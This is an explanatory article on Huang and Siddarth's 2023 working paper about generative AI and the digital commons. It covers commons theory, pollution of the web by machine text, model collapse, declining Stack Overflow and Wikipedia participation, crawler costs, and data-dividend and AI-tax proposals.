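# "Generative AI and the Digital Commons": Huang and Siddarth's 2023 governance proposal

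## The paper and its idea of a digital commons

*Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (2023) is a working paper by Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth about the openly accessible internet material that companies use to build generative AI. Huang and Siddarth argue that generative models may degrade the shared resources they depend on, and that no process exists for returning the value companies capture to the people who produced the data. They find existing law poorly suited to either problem. Privacy rules mostly concern data that belongs to one person, and copyright concerns works with an owner, but these models draw on material that a great many people made collectively. The paper ends with three proposals for governing the models.

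Huang and Siddarth founded the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that looks for ways to give ordinary people a say in how new technologies develop. Siddarth had been a political economist at Microsoft and had held a post at the Ostrom Workshop, the Indiana University research centre where the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage shared resources. Huang had been a research engineer at DeepMind whose work included language models. Open Future (2023), a European think tank, announced the working paper on 7 February in a notice of the same title, about ten weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and Huang and Siddarth posted it to the preprint server arXiv on 20 March. Later that year they persuaded the AI company Anthropic to test rules for its chatbot that 1,000 members of the public had helped to write. According to a profile in TIME, Huang left the project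 in September 2024 to join the Anthropic team that had done that work.

Huang and Siddarth use the term "generative foundation model" (GFM) for a neural network that learns from large amounts of varied data, generates text, images or code, and can be adapted to many tasks. Their examples include OpenAI's GPT models and the image generator Stable Diffusion.

To build a language model of this kind, a developer first gathers an enormous amount of text. Some comes from the developer's own crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page and copy what they find, and some from ready-made collections such as Common Crawl, a nonprofit's open archive of web pages. The developer then filters the text. For WebText, a dataset behind the early GPT models, OpenAI chose which pages to keep using Reddit's "karma" scores, which reflect users' votes, so Reddit's users contributed editorial judgement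 as well as writing. In training, the network takes in a stretch of text and predicts the next word, and the training program adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the right word slightly more likely. The program repeats this over billions of words or more. The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it more briefly on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as sample answers that people have written or their judgements about which of two answers is better.

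Huang and Siddarth write that much of a model's value comes from the commons, while the profits "may be disproportionately captured" by the companies that make it. They grant that users benefit too, including some who contributed to the training data, and they leave open whether anyone owes direct compensation. They also say that very few of the risks they list had been studied in the context of these models, and none extensively.

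### What the definition takes in

Huang and Siddarth divide the digital commons into information and infrastructure. The information is anything online that "we all benefit from, own and contribute to together". Their traditional examples are wikis, snapshots in internet archives, public software repositories, and images under Creative Commons licences, which copyright holders use to let anyone reuse a work on stated conditions. To these they add discussion sites such as Reddit and news sites such as The Guardian. They acknowledge that somebody hosts all of this and that collective control varies from site to site. They include a site if access is reasonably open, with few barriers to using it or contributing to it.

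Infrastructure covers physical things such as internet cables, institutions such as the bodies that set technical standards for the web, and technology such as open-source libraries, the reusable code that much of the world's software depends on. Huang and Siddarth expected AI's own components to become infrastructure too. They reasoned that if GFM products began to replace ordinary software, a free machine-learning library such as PyTorch could become critical infrastructure.

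Huang and Siddarth also count model outputs as part of the commons. A model therefore both draws on the commons and adds to it, which is why they can speak of pollution. They tie four of their seven risks directly to the shared resource: low-quality material, damage to democratic self-determination, growing sameness of content, and weaker incentives for people to contribute. They relate two others, economic concentration and the loss of work to automation, to the question of what a company owes people whose public data helped build a product that may work against their interests.

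### Whether a digital commons can run out

Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its provider can keep people from using it at reasonable cost. In 1977 Vincent and Elinor Ostrom crossed these two properties to get four types of good. Hess and Ostrom (2007), in *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons*, give the grid with these examples:

| | One person's use leaves as much for others | One person's use leaves less for others |
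|---|---|---|
| **Hard to exclude people** | Public goods: useful knowledge, sunsets | Common-pool resources: libraries, irrigation systems |
| **Easy to exclude people** | Club goods: journal subscriptions, day-care centres | Private goods: personal computers, doughnuts |

Huang and Siddarth class commons as common-pool resources, which are "both rival and non-excludable" and so may suffer a "tragedy of the commons". Later, when arguing for the benefits of open access, they refer to "non-rivalrous digital goods". The same good cannot be both rival and non-rivalrous. A Wikipedia article is non-rivalrous, since copying it or training a model on it leaves the text intact for other readers.

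The slip matters because the tragedy depends on rivalry, meaning that one person's use of a resource leaves less for others. The biologist Garrett Hardin, who made the phrase "tragedy of the commons" famous in 1968, imagined herders sharing a pasture. Each herder keeps the whole gain from an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so everyone adds animals until the pasture fails. Hess and Ostrom point out that knowledge, by contrast, generally does more good when more people use it.

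The contradiction eases once the parts of a digital commons are considered separately, because some are more rival than others. Hess and Ostrom (2003), in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, distinguish three things that the word "information" covers. An idea is available to everyone who learns it. An artifact, such as a book or a web page, expresses the idea, and a digital artifact can serve many readers at once. A facility, such as a library or the internet, stores and delivers artifacts, and it decays without investment in maintenance. Even facilities vary in how rival they are. Hess and Ostrom (2005), in *A Framework for Analyzing the Knowledge Commons*, accept that many digital facilities can make information non-rival, "at least over time", though they also cite studies of congestion when demand peaks and bandwidth falls short.

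A small case in the 2007 book shows that a digital commons can run short of money and of people to maintain it. The economists James Cox and Todd Swarthout had helped to create EconPort, a free online library of teaching materials and software for economics experiments. They describe it as a public good for its users and a commons on the supply side. Heavy use was not much of a threat, because they had designed the software so that a running experiment put no extra load on the library's server. Maintaining EconPort was harder, because the computer scientists on the project had little reason to continue once grants ended, and outside programmers, though invited, had not contributed software. When the University of Arizona college that housed the project made severe budget cuts, Cox and Swarthout moved to another university and took responsibility for EconPort with them.

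Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, concludes from Hess and Ostrom's work that copying a dataset does not diminish it, but that hosting, documenting and curating it use up limited money and labour. By the same reasoning, the text in Huang and Siddarth's digital commons is non-rival but its upkeep is rival, which is probably the most charitable reading of their two phrases.

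If copying uses nothing up, training on a page does not in itself harm the commons, so Huang and Siddarth have to show that it harms the commons' upkeep. That could happen if server costs rise (crawler traffic at Wikimedia is an example), if volunteers drift away, or if editors spend hours removing machine-made errors. They quote a list of threats that rightly leaves out overuse: "undersupply, inadequate legal frameworks, pollution, lack of quality or findability".

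Hess and Ostrom write that in a university's online research archive, the free rider is the professor who fails to deposit papers, while outsiders who read and download "enhance the quality of the resource by using it". An AI developer doesn't fit either description well. It is an outsider and takes nothing away by copying, but its crawler will not go on to correct a Wikipedia article or donate, as a human reader might.

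### Who can keep whom out

"Non-excludable" is harder to rescue than "rival", as the paper's own examples show.

Wikipedia comes closest. Its licence lets anyone copy the text, even for profit, if they give credit and release adaptations on the same terms. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the servers, cannot withdraw that permission for text already published. Volunteers write most of the rules for editing and choose administrators from among themselves. Administrators can block people who vandalise articles, often briefly at first and for longer if they persist. Such blocks protect volunteers' time, and people who only read or copy are hardly ever excluded.

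Reddit's users write the posts and volunteer moderators run the individual forums, but a company owns the site and can refuse crawlers or charge outside programs to read the posts. The Guardian's publisher controls what appears on its site, and the public contributes little beyond comments and letters, so the newspaper hardly meets even the 2023 paper's own test of few barriers to contributing. Its website is open because its owner chooses to keep it so. Both companies have since sold access to AI developers. On the Ostroms' grid, their archives look more like club goods than common-pool resources.

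Hess and Ostrom stress that a common-pool resource may belong to a government, a community, a firm or nobody. They divide property into separate rights to enter, take something away, manage, exclude others, and sell or lease the rights of management and exclusion. Comparing who holds these rights on the three sites is more informative than asking whether each site is a commons. Wikipedia's readers may enter and take material, its editors share in management, and nobody can sell exclusive control of the text. Reddit's moderators have some management rights, but the company keeps the final power to exclude and to sell. The Guardian's readers have little more than the right to enter.

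These rights also distinguish a governed commons from open access, a distinction central to Ostrom's answer to Hardin. Hardin's pasture had no rules about who could graze animals there or how many. Ostrom and other researchers found irrigation systems, fisheries and forests that groups had sustained for long periods by deciding who belonged, letting members help change the rules, watching for breaches, and punishing them mildly at first. Hess and Ostrom define common property in this sense as a system in which a clearly defined group has the right to keep outsiders from using the resource, a right nobody has under open access. *Open Access and Information Commons* (2020) likewise observes that the Ostrom school's theory requires excluding non-members. It is uncertain how far Ostrom's findings apply to the web. Hess and Ostrom say the findings came from small, homogeneous systems, and they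 leave the application to large knowledge commons to further research.

Siddarth knew this literature well, having co-written *A Practical Framework for Applying Ostrom’s Principles to Data Commons Governance* (Ruhaak, Bloom and colleagues, 2021), which turns Ostrom's principles into questions for communities that pool data. In that guide, a data commons arises when a group decides together to organise a system for governing a shared data resource. The group might publish its data, keep most of it private, or forbid commercial reuse. The 2023 definition no longer requires such a group, so a site can qualify by being open even if the people who fill it have no say in running it. That is closer to the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's idea of a commons, which Hess and Ostrom quote as the part of the world "we all get to enjoy without the permission of any".

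The wider definition makes sense because developers scrape encyclopedia articles, forum threads and news reports together, and a definition confined to self-governing communities would leave out much of what the models learn from. People who post on a company's forum also lose something if machine-made text overwhelms it, even though they never had a vote in how it was run.

But the wider definition leaves it unclear who should receive any value returned. The Guardian has an owner that can bargain. A payment to Reddit goes to the company, and the people who wrote the posts may get none of it. Wikipedia's editors have a foundation that runs their servers, but it doesn't exactly represent them.

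The definition is also of little help in judging exclusion. If Reddit blocks crawlers, less material is openly accessible, so by Huang and Siddarth's test the commons has shrunk. Under Ostrom's distinction, a commons needs some power to exclude, and it matters whether that power was used by a company to protect something it can sell or by the people who maintain the resource to protect their own work. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) makes that question easier to ask with a narrower definition, which treats the digital commons as a collaborative, decentralised way of governing knowledge as well as a body of content. By that standard, The Guardian is not part of the commons, and Reddit is part of it only to the extent that its users and moderators run it.

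## How generative models could damage the commons

Huang and Siddarth list seven risks: a flood of low-quality material, damage to self-determination and democracy, increasingly similar content, weaker incentives to contribute to open sites, economic concentration, precarious work and large-scale automation, and unpredictable dangers from highly capable systems. The first four bear most directly on the commons. Researchers had hardly studied any of the seven in 2023, but they have since measured low-quality material, similarity of content and falling contributions in some detail. They have also begun to document the closing off of open material, which Huang and Siddarth expected weaker incentives to cause.

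### Pollution and model collapse

Spammers had software that generated web pages long before ChatGPT, but adapting it to each new use took specialised work. Huang and Siddarth argue that a generative model is a bigger threat because it writes much faster than people, handles almost any kind of text and takes little technical skill to use. Its mistakes are often subtle, so readers may miss them. As people use models for marketing copy, blog posts and essays, the text ends up on the open web, where crawlers collect it as training data for later models.

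Huang and Siddarth had a precedent in Wikipedia. Bots had written most of the articles in its Cebuano and Swedish editions, and material in the Scots edition turned out to be plainly wrong. AI researchers generally treat Wikipedia as good human writing, so they trained models on such text, which made the models worse.

Huang and Siddarth compare the danger to what nuclear weapons and climate change did to radiocarbon dating. Living things take in a little radioactive carbon from the air, and after they die it decays at a known rate, so the amount left shows how long ago they died. Bomb tests added radioactive carbon to the atmosphere, while fossil fuels, which contain almost none, diluted it. The standard method therefore fails on samples from after a certain time but still works on older ones. Similarly, text from before chatbots remains usable, but at some point newer material from the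 web may no longer be good enough for standard training methods.

The extreme case is model collapse, in which models that learn from the output of earlier models lose quality and variety with each generation. For example, suppose a phrase occurs once in every 10,000 sentences, and a new model learns from 10,000 sentences written by an older one. Even if the older model uses the phrase at exactly the right rate, the chance that the sample doesn't contain it is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. If the phrase is missing, the new model has no example to learn from, and neither does any later model that learns only from its output. Rare patterns therefore drop out over successive generations while common ones survive, and each model also picks up its predecessor's mistakes.

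Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, give the most careful estimate of how much of the web is now machine-written. They ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages sampled from Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They then corrected for detection errors, partly by checking how often the detectors flagged pages from before 2022, when there was very little AI text. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

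Other estimates of how much online text is written by AI range from a tenth to a half. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) covers English-language pages of any age, while Dolezal, Alam and colleagues' *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026) covers only newly published websites. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports a count of new articles by the marketing firm Graphite.

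| Source | What it counted | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages with at least 500 characters of text | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The English-only pages among these | August 2026 | 33% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages of any age | July 2026 | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages from after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | Over a third |
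| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language websites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Axios, on Graphite | New English articles and list articles | Early 2026 | About half |

Search Engine Journal attributes most of the gap between Pew and Graphite to their samples, since Pew included forums, homepages and category pages, where people have less use for AI. The threefold gap between Pew's figure for English pages and that of Visokay and colleagues is harder to explain, because both used Common Crawl and the same detector, Open Pangram. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little text and corrected for AI text that the detectors missed, which may explain some of the difference but perhaps not all. For English pages overall, any figure from a tenth to a third is defensible.

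All these figures are far below a 2022 forecast by Europol, the European Union's police agency, that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026 (Axios, *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*, 2025). Graphite's figure for AI's share of new articles has also been flat since early 2025. Growth in AI's share of all pages can still speed up, because the stock of pages keeps changing even if the mix of new articles stays the same.

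AI text is also less common on the websites that matter most to the commons. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many other sites link to them and how important the linking sites are. In the top tier, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, about 12% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% in the bottom tier. The two lowest tiers, where a typical site might belong to a dog-walking service or a roofing contractor, accounted for nearly four-fifths of the increase in AI text since 2021. On US government and university sites, about 6% of pages contained AI text.

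The evidence on Wikipedia is older or narrower. The Living Library's *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* summarises a 2024 study in which detectors flagged over 5% of new English articles as AI-generated. The detectors' thresholds were set so that they would wrongly flag 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5. The flagged articles were typically of lower quality, and many were self-promotional. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* estimates the models' influence at about 1% in certain categories, based on changes in the articles' wording.

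The extra work for editors may matter more than the percentage. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) describes students in the nonprofit's university programme pasting in chatbot text. The text reads like an encyclopedia and cites sources, but often the cited source does not contain the claim, and someone has to open it to find out. After Wiki Education began warning students in mid-2025, the share of their contributions that its detector flagged fell to just above 10%. In March 2026 the English Wikipedia's editors banned adding chatbot text to articles, with exceptions for translation and minor copy-editing.

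It is less clear that the web as a whole has become less accurate. Dolezal and colleagues compared the rate of false statements in monthly samples with the share of AI text in them and found no significant relationship, although most of the American adults they surveyed believed there was one. With only 33 months of data, they could have missed a modest effect.

Models have meanwhile kept improving, for reasons that the collapse scenario leaves out. In the pure form of that scenario, each generation of models learns only from the previous generation's output, but developers still have the older human text and can add newer material to it. They can also choose which pages to keep, and Huang and Siddarth made their warning conditional on careless filtering. Dolezal and colleagues expect the later stages of training to escape most of the damage because these stages rely less on the web and mostly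 use newly generated data or practice environments. For instance, a developer can have a model write thousands of programs and train it on those that pass a test, so that this machine-made data, unlike a stray blog post, has been checked.

None of that reduces the amount of generated text on the web. Huang and Siddarth worried about social scientists who use the web to study how people write, and these researchers cannot use programming exercises instead. It is also unsettled whether training on a mixture of text from many different models causes the same decline as training a model on its own output.

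### Growing sameness

Huang and Siddarth expected content to grow more alike, such as in its sentiment on popular issues, because so much of it would come from one or a few popular models.

Dolezal and colleagues tested this with software that turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They scored pairs of pages from zero (no similarity) to one (the closest possible match). Pairs of AI-written or AI-assisted pages averaged 0.070 and pairs of other pages 0.053, so the AI pages were about 33% more alike. Both averages are close to zero, however, so two AI pages picked at random still have little in common. Pages were also more alike in months with more AI text (a correlation of 0.47). Some of the similarity may come from what people use AI for, since a sample with many commercial pages would be repetitive whoever wrote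 it.

Later evidence supports the example about sentiment. AI pages scored 0.70 on a measure of positive tone, compared with 0.34 for other pages. The evidence on writing style is weaker. Although 83% of the people surveyed thought that individual styles were giving way to a uniform voice, Dolezal and colleagues found no significant trend. Some particular habits have spread, however. Pew Research Center found that em dashes were about twice as common in 2026 as in 2023.

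### Fewer contributions

Free reuse spreads the work of Wikipedia's volunteers, but people who get an answer from a search engine or chatbot have no need to visit Wikipedia. Huang and Siddarth call this the "paradox of reuse", a term from a 2017 paper by McMahon and colleagues. The more widely other services reuse a site's content, the fewer visitors, and therefore potential contributors, the site may get.

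Henner (2026), in *Wikipedia at 25*, argues that lost visits matter to Wikipedia even though it sells no advertising. Henner, a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board who wrote the essay with an AI model's help, says the best source of new editors has always been readers who notice an error or a gap and click "edit". Readers also see donation banners, and donations supply almost all of Wikimedia's revenue.

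Huang and Siddarth add that people may let a model produce what they would once have written or drawn themselves. Others may keep their work private because they fear AI will replace them, or because nobody will credit them.

The best early test came from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions in public. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs reported in 2024 that activity there fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites in Russia and China. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons*, which cites the result, explains that ChatGPT was not readily available in those two countries. A worldwide drop in programmers' questions should have reduced activity on the Russian and Chinese sites too, so the researchers could attribute the extra fall on Stack Overflow to ChatGPT, provided that the sites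 would otherwise have followed the same trend. Some programmers in Russia and China may have got around the restrictions, which would have reduced the measured difference, so the true effect may have been larger.

That fall now looks small. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, gives the monthly number of new questions from the site's public database:

| Month | New questions |
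|---|---|
| March 2014, the peak | 207,169 |
| November 2022, ChatGPT's release | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The database omits deleted questions, and moderators have had longer to delete older ones, so the real decline is probably steeper. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) used an August query that still showed 207,204 questions for the peak month, 35 more than Cornelißen found in October.

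Stack Overflow's decline began before ChatGPT. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start to around 2014, and the site had lost 47% of its monthly questions before the chatbot appeared. But that loss took more than eight years, and the remaining monthly volume then fell by 99% in less than four. The earlier trend cannot explain this acceleration, and by far the most likely cause is a tool that answers programming questions instantly and privately.

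In a post quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), Stack Overflow's head of community replied that such headlines "confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge". This is true of archived answers, which anyone can still read. It does not hold for software released this year, because other programmers cannot find answers given in private chats.

Early evidence was more hopeful. Neha Sharma and a colleague named Li studied 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions from 2018 to 2023, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* After ChatGPT's release, questions that combined technical topics in new ways rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month. People seemed to be taking routine problems to the chatbot and saving unusual ones for other people. By September 2026, however, the whole site was getting fewer questions a month than that increase.

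Wikipedia's losses are much milder. According to Pew Research Center, the Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen roughly 8% from the same months of 2024. The foundation blames chatbots and search engines that summarise its articles, and 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* quotes its warning that fewer visits may mean fewer volunteers and donors. For one part of this decline, Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* a University of Washington estimate that Google's AI summaries cut visits from search to Wikipedia by about 5%, though Google disputes the measure.

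Henner doubts that AI is the main cause and calls it "an accelerant, not the fire". New registrations on Wikimedia's sites fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, and the decline began well before ChatGPT. Edits rose by 37% over the same period. In its draft plan of April 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation (2026) described falling page views and rising bot traffic as "a structural shift", not a temporary change.

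The two sites probably differ because people contribute to them for different reasons. Someone who asks a question on Stack Overflow wants an answer, and if a chatbot supplies it, the question is never posted. People edit Wikipedia to improve an article, and a chatbot's answer doesn't do that for them. The paradox of reuse therefore affects Wikipedia more slowly, by reducing the number of readers who might become editors.

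Huang and Siddarth also acknowledge a counterargument to their concern, that AI might help more people make things, or help people make more of them. Dolezal and colleagues likewise expect it to help people who write in a second language or struggle with writing. The volume of new AI-assisted pages suggests that output has grown. Whether this benefits the commons depends on who checks the material, and volunteers still do that work on Wikipedia.

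### Enclosure and the load from crawlers

Huang and Siddarth feared that people who don't want their work used to train AI models would move it to private services that crawlers cannot read. For example, artists might choose Facebook over a more open site such as ArtStation, which would strengthen companies that restrict access to information.

Website owners have also begun to shut crawlers out of pages that people can still read. They usually use robots.txt, a file that asks crawlers, by name, to stay away from all or part of a site. Compliance is voluntary, and some crawlers ignore the file or hide their names. Owners can also forbid scraping in their terms of service or pay for a blocking service. Shayne Longpre and colleagues documented a significant rise in such restrictions in 2024, as *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* notes. These tools distinguish poorly between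 purposes, so they can also stop researchers and web archives, whose work serves the public. Enclosure can also extend to public-domain books, since some companies that hold digitised copies claim the exclusive right to use them for AI training.

The 2023 list of risks omits the cost of serving the crawlers. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that crawlers caused 65% of its most expensive traffic and that the bandwidth used to download its images, video and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024. A site can serve popular pages cheaply by keeping copies close to its readers, but a bulk crawler also requests obscure pages, which have to come from the central servers. The foundation had trouble serving its human readers during traffic spikes, so in this case one user's demand does leave less capacity for others.

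These costs have also led to enclosure. McDonald, Currie and colleagues (2026), in *Re:Commons*, draw on interviews and workshops with 115 people connected with museums, archives and other cultural heritage institutions. Many of these institutions received so much automated traffic that it resembled a deliberate attack on their servers. They could not afford the traffic and had nobody to negotiate with, so they put up firewalls, which McDonald and colleagues call "new enclosures". Huang and Siddarth had expected people to withdraw because they objected to AI training, but these institutions were willing to share their collections with AI companies.

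### The forecast that good text would run out

Huang and Siddarth also cite a 2022 analysis by Villalobos and colleagues, which estimated that developers would run out of high-quality language data for training by 2026. They mention it while discussing how fast models can fill the web with generated text, but the shortage is a separate problem, because training sets could grow faster than people write good text even if models added nothing to the web.

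The year is almost over and models are still improving, so the forecast was wrong if it meant that progress would stop for lack of text. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the largest developers have used up the best public writing, because many do not disclose their datasets. Those developers have found other material to train on, including the generated data and practice environments that Dolezal and colleagues describe. This material suits skills that a computer can test, such as programming. But developers still depend on people to observe recent events, or how a new medicine works in practice, and write about them publicly.

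## Data dividends and other ways to pay for data

Huang and Siddarth leave open whether companies that train AI on public data owe anything to the people who made the data. The question is most pressing when the product competes with those people, for example when an illustrator loses commissions to an image generator trained on the illustrator's pictures.

### What developers might owe

Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, argue for paying contributors. AI developers collect text and pictures without bearing the cost of producing them, so part of their income is economic rent, meaning income above what it takes to bring a product to market. When people paid to use OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, the fees went to OpenAI, although the model could not have existed without artists' work. Chan and colleagues add that people may stop contributing if they get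 no support or feel that someone has stolen their work.

There is also a good case against paying for data. Training leaves the original text intact, and people have always learned from public writing without owing its authors a share of their later earnings. Many contributors, including Wikipedia's editors, gave permission in advance by publishing under an open licence. Contributors also benefit because they can use the models, often for free. One person's contribution is worth almost nothing to a developer. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that withholding a few pieces of data would probably make no significant difference to a model.

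That last point is a stronger argument against paying people individually than against paying at all, because the contributions are collectively indispensable. The comparison with human readers is also limited, since no single reader could compete with thousands of illustrators at once. Still, it is easier to argue that companies should help maintain a shared resource that they depend on and whose running costs they increase than to show that a company owes a particular person money for a forum post.

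Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026) give a different reason for an obligation in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, written for Creative Commons and the advocacy group Public Knowledge. They argue that the open web rested on a bargain in which creators and publishers supplied content and platforms gave them acknowledgement and traffic in return. In their view, AI companies broke this bargain by taking the content and sending few visitors back. They cite a report that 30% of all scraping violates sites' robots.txt instructions. Publishers have responded with blocks, lawsuits and paid licences. Macpherson and Tumadóttir fear that these responses will benefit large AI developers and rights holders while shutting out everyone else, so they call for a new bargain, imposed by policymakers if necessary.

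Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian specialist in online learning, replied in a commentary of the same title that "there was never a 'bargain' to begin with". He writes that most people who post online are "just talking to each other" and have no business model for AI to disrupt. He expects a new bargain to favour institutions and burden everyone else with legal terms.

Downes is right about most bloggers and forum users, because nobody promised them anything. News publishers did rely on visitors from search engines, but mostly by custom rather than agreement. If there was no bargain, an obligation to pay needs some other basis, such as harm to contributors or the cost of upkeep. For example, crawlers add to Wikimedia's server costs regardless of what its volunteers expected when they wrote the articles.

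### How a data dividend works

A data dividend is a tax or levy on companies that profit from people's data, and the government spends the money on public goods or pays it to citizens. The idea became prominent in February 2019, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said in a speech that consumers should "share in the wealth that is created from their data" (Fortune, 2019). According to KQED, Newsom had asked aides to develop a proposal but gave no hint of whether it would be a tax, a refund to customers or something else.

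A group of scholars and practitioners worked out a plan in the California Data Dividends Working Group's *Data Dividends Working Paper* (2020). Huang and Siddarth cite a later version, the Berggruen Institute's *A Data Dividend that Works*, which Yakov Feygin and colleagues published in 2021.

The plan's main element is a "data dependence" tax. California would work out how much of a company's revenue came from the state, based on the company's sales and number of users there, and set the tax rate by how many Californians' data the company stored. If a social network earned $50 billion worldwide and a tenth of that came from California, the tax would apply to $5 billion, and a rate of 1% would raise $50 million. The 1% is only an illustration, because the California Data Dividends Working Group did not recommend rates. A car dealership that uses customer data to schedule appointments would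 have too few users to pay anything.

The state would spend the money on things like education, public wifi or savings accounts for newborn children. A new public body, the Data Relations Board, would study the data economy, advise the government and check whether the spending was working. The group decided against paying people according to the value of their data, reasoning that data is valuable mainly in combination, so it is "our data" rather than "my data", and that individual valuations could create new inequalities.

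Huang and Siddarth list data dividends among the existing proposals, but they note that the idea was aimed at large companies hoarding user data and that "in this case it may not be as relevant". They still see two advantages: governments would find it easier to make companies comply than to ask every internet user to opt in to training, and the tax could send money back to the commons.

They are right that the number of users whose data a company stores is a poor measure of how much public text it has trained on. A small developer that had copied most of the web could owe nothing under the Californian plan, while a social network that had never built a language model could owe a great deal.

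Redesigning the tax for AI runs into the further problems that Huang and Siddarth raise:

- **Whom to tax.** One company may train a model and another may sell a product that uses it. If a government taxes both, it charges twice for the same data. If it taxes only the developer, a foreign developer may escape.
- **Above what revenue.** A tax on high-revenue companies alone would spare start-ups, but it would also give companies a reason to stay under the threshold or split up.
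- **How to count data.** Huang and Siddarth mention counting the unique data points in a model. It is unclear whether a ten-word comment and a long encyclopedia article should each count as one, or how to treat an article that 50 other sites have copied.
- **Which jurisdiction.** The web's contributors live all over the world, but each government can tax only within its own reach. States have less room still. Maryland's tax on digital advertising faced legal challenges over interference with commerce between states and a federal law limiting taxes on the internet.

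They also cite a worry that people will see their data mainly as something to sell and overlook their rights over it. Opponents of data dividends add that customers would end up paying. The National Taxpayers Union, an American group that campaigns for lower taxes, argues that such plans began as payments to users and became an ordinary new tax that would be enormously complex to administer.

The choice of recipient matters because a levy shared among a whole population can give each person very little. A 1% levy on a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would raise $100 million. Shared equally among 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States, that is about $0.29 each. Giving everyone $1,000 a year would take $340 billion, or 34 times the developer's annual revenue.

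The same $100 million would cover about half of the Wikimedia Foundation's annual spending, or give ten smaller institutions $10 million each. Funding institutions would also benefit contributors abroad, who would get nothing from a payment to American residents. Lamchek (2025), in *Human rights and taxation in the digital economy*, likewise argues that the overall effect of a data tax depends on whether it funds a basic income or cheaper public goods.

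### AI taxes proposed in 2026

American politicians have since proposed far larger sums. Many of their plans use the argument for a data dividend, but they are hardly payments for data. With a payment for data, a company would generally owe less if it used less of other people's data.

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026 would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, which they would pay in stock to a new public fund (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). McNeal (*US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, 2026) gives an estimate of $7 trillion for the fund and about $1,000 per person from an initial 5% annual dividend. Sanders presents the plan as a way to "reclaim what was stolen from us" (quoted in Hale, 2026), but two companies worth the same amount would hand over the same amount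 of stock even if one had licensed all its training data and the other had paid for none.

James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, made the link to data more explicit. Knight (2026), in *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center*, quotes him as saying that if companies use "our collective intellectual property, then we want our royalty checks". His plan, however, would give citizens a share of AI companies' profits, whereas a royalty normally depends on how much of someone's work a company uses. The law professors Sarah Polcz and Jeremy Bearer-Friend (2026) also favour public ownership, and in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* they call a tax the best way to make the public a co-owner of AI.

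Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, describes another bill, which would tax tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The money would pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care as automation spreads. Companies would pay according to how much people used their models, regardless of what data the models were trained on.

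The closest thing to a payment for data is in Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026). Only three of its options are data taxes: a general one, one on surveillance data and one on data brokers, which are companies that trade in personal information. Ramzanali also points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they make no profit. The Californian group had chosen to tax revenue for much the same reason.

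Stock and tokens are probably more popular than data as a basis for taxes because they are easier to count, but Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) reports that governments are struggling to define what they would tax. Companies already count tokens to bill their customers, but different models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, so a tax per token would depend partly on an engineering choice. Huang and Siddarth's question about how to count data is even harder, and none of the large proposals answers it.

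### Copyright, individual ownership and retraining

The other existing remedies that Huang and Siddarth consider are stricter copyright, individual ownership of data, and help for workers whose jobs AI automates.

One advantage of copyright is that the law and the courts already exist. But Huang and Siddarth thought that most AI training was probably legal in the United States under fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh several factors, including whether the new use transforms the material into something different and whether it harms the market for the original. Huang and Siddarth expected training usually to be transformative enough, though they thought the defence might fail when a model copies an artist's expression, such as when a user asks for a picture in a living painter's style.

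Huang and Siddarth also thought strict copyright could backfire. If developers needed a licence for everything, companies with large private collections of data would gain an advantage over small developers that relied on the open web. Platforms would have more reason to hoard what their users wrote. Publishers and other large rights holders might make training rights a standard part of their contracts for everything they bought, so creators would gain little.

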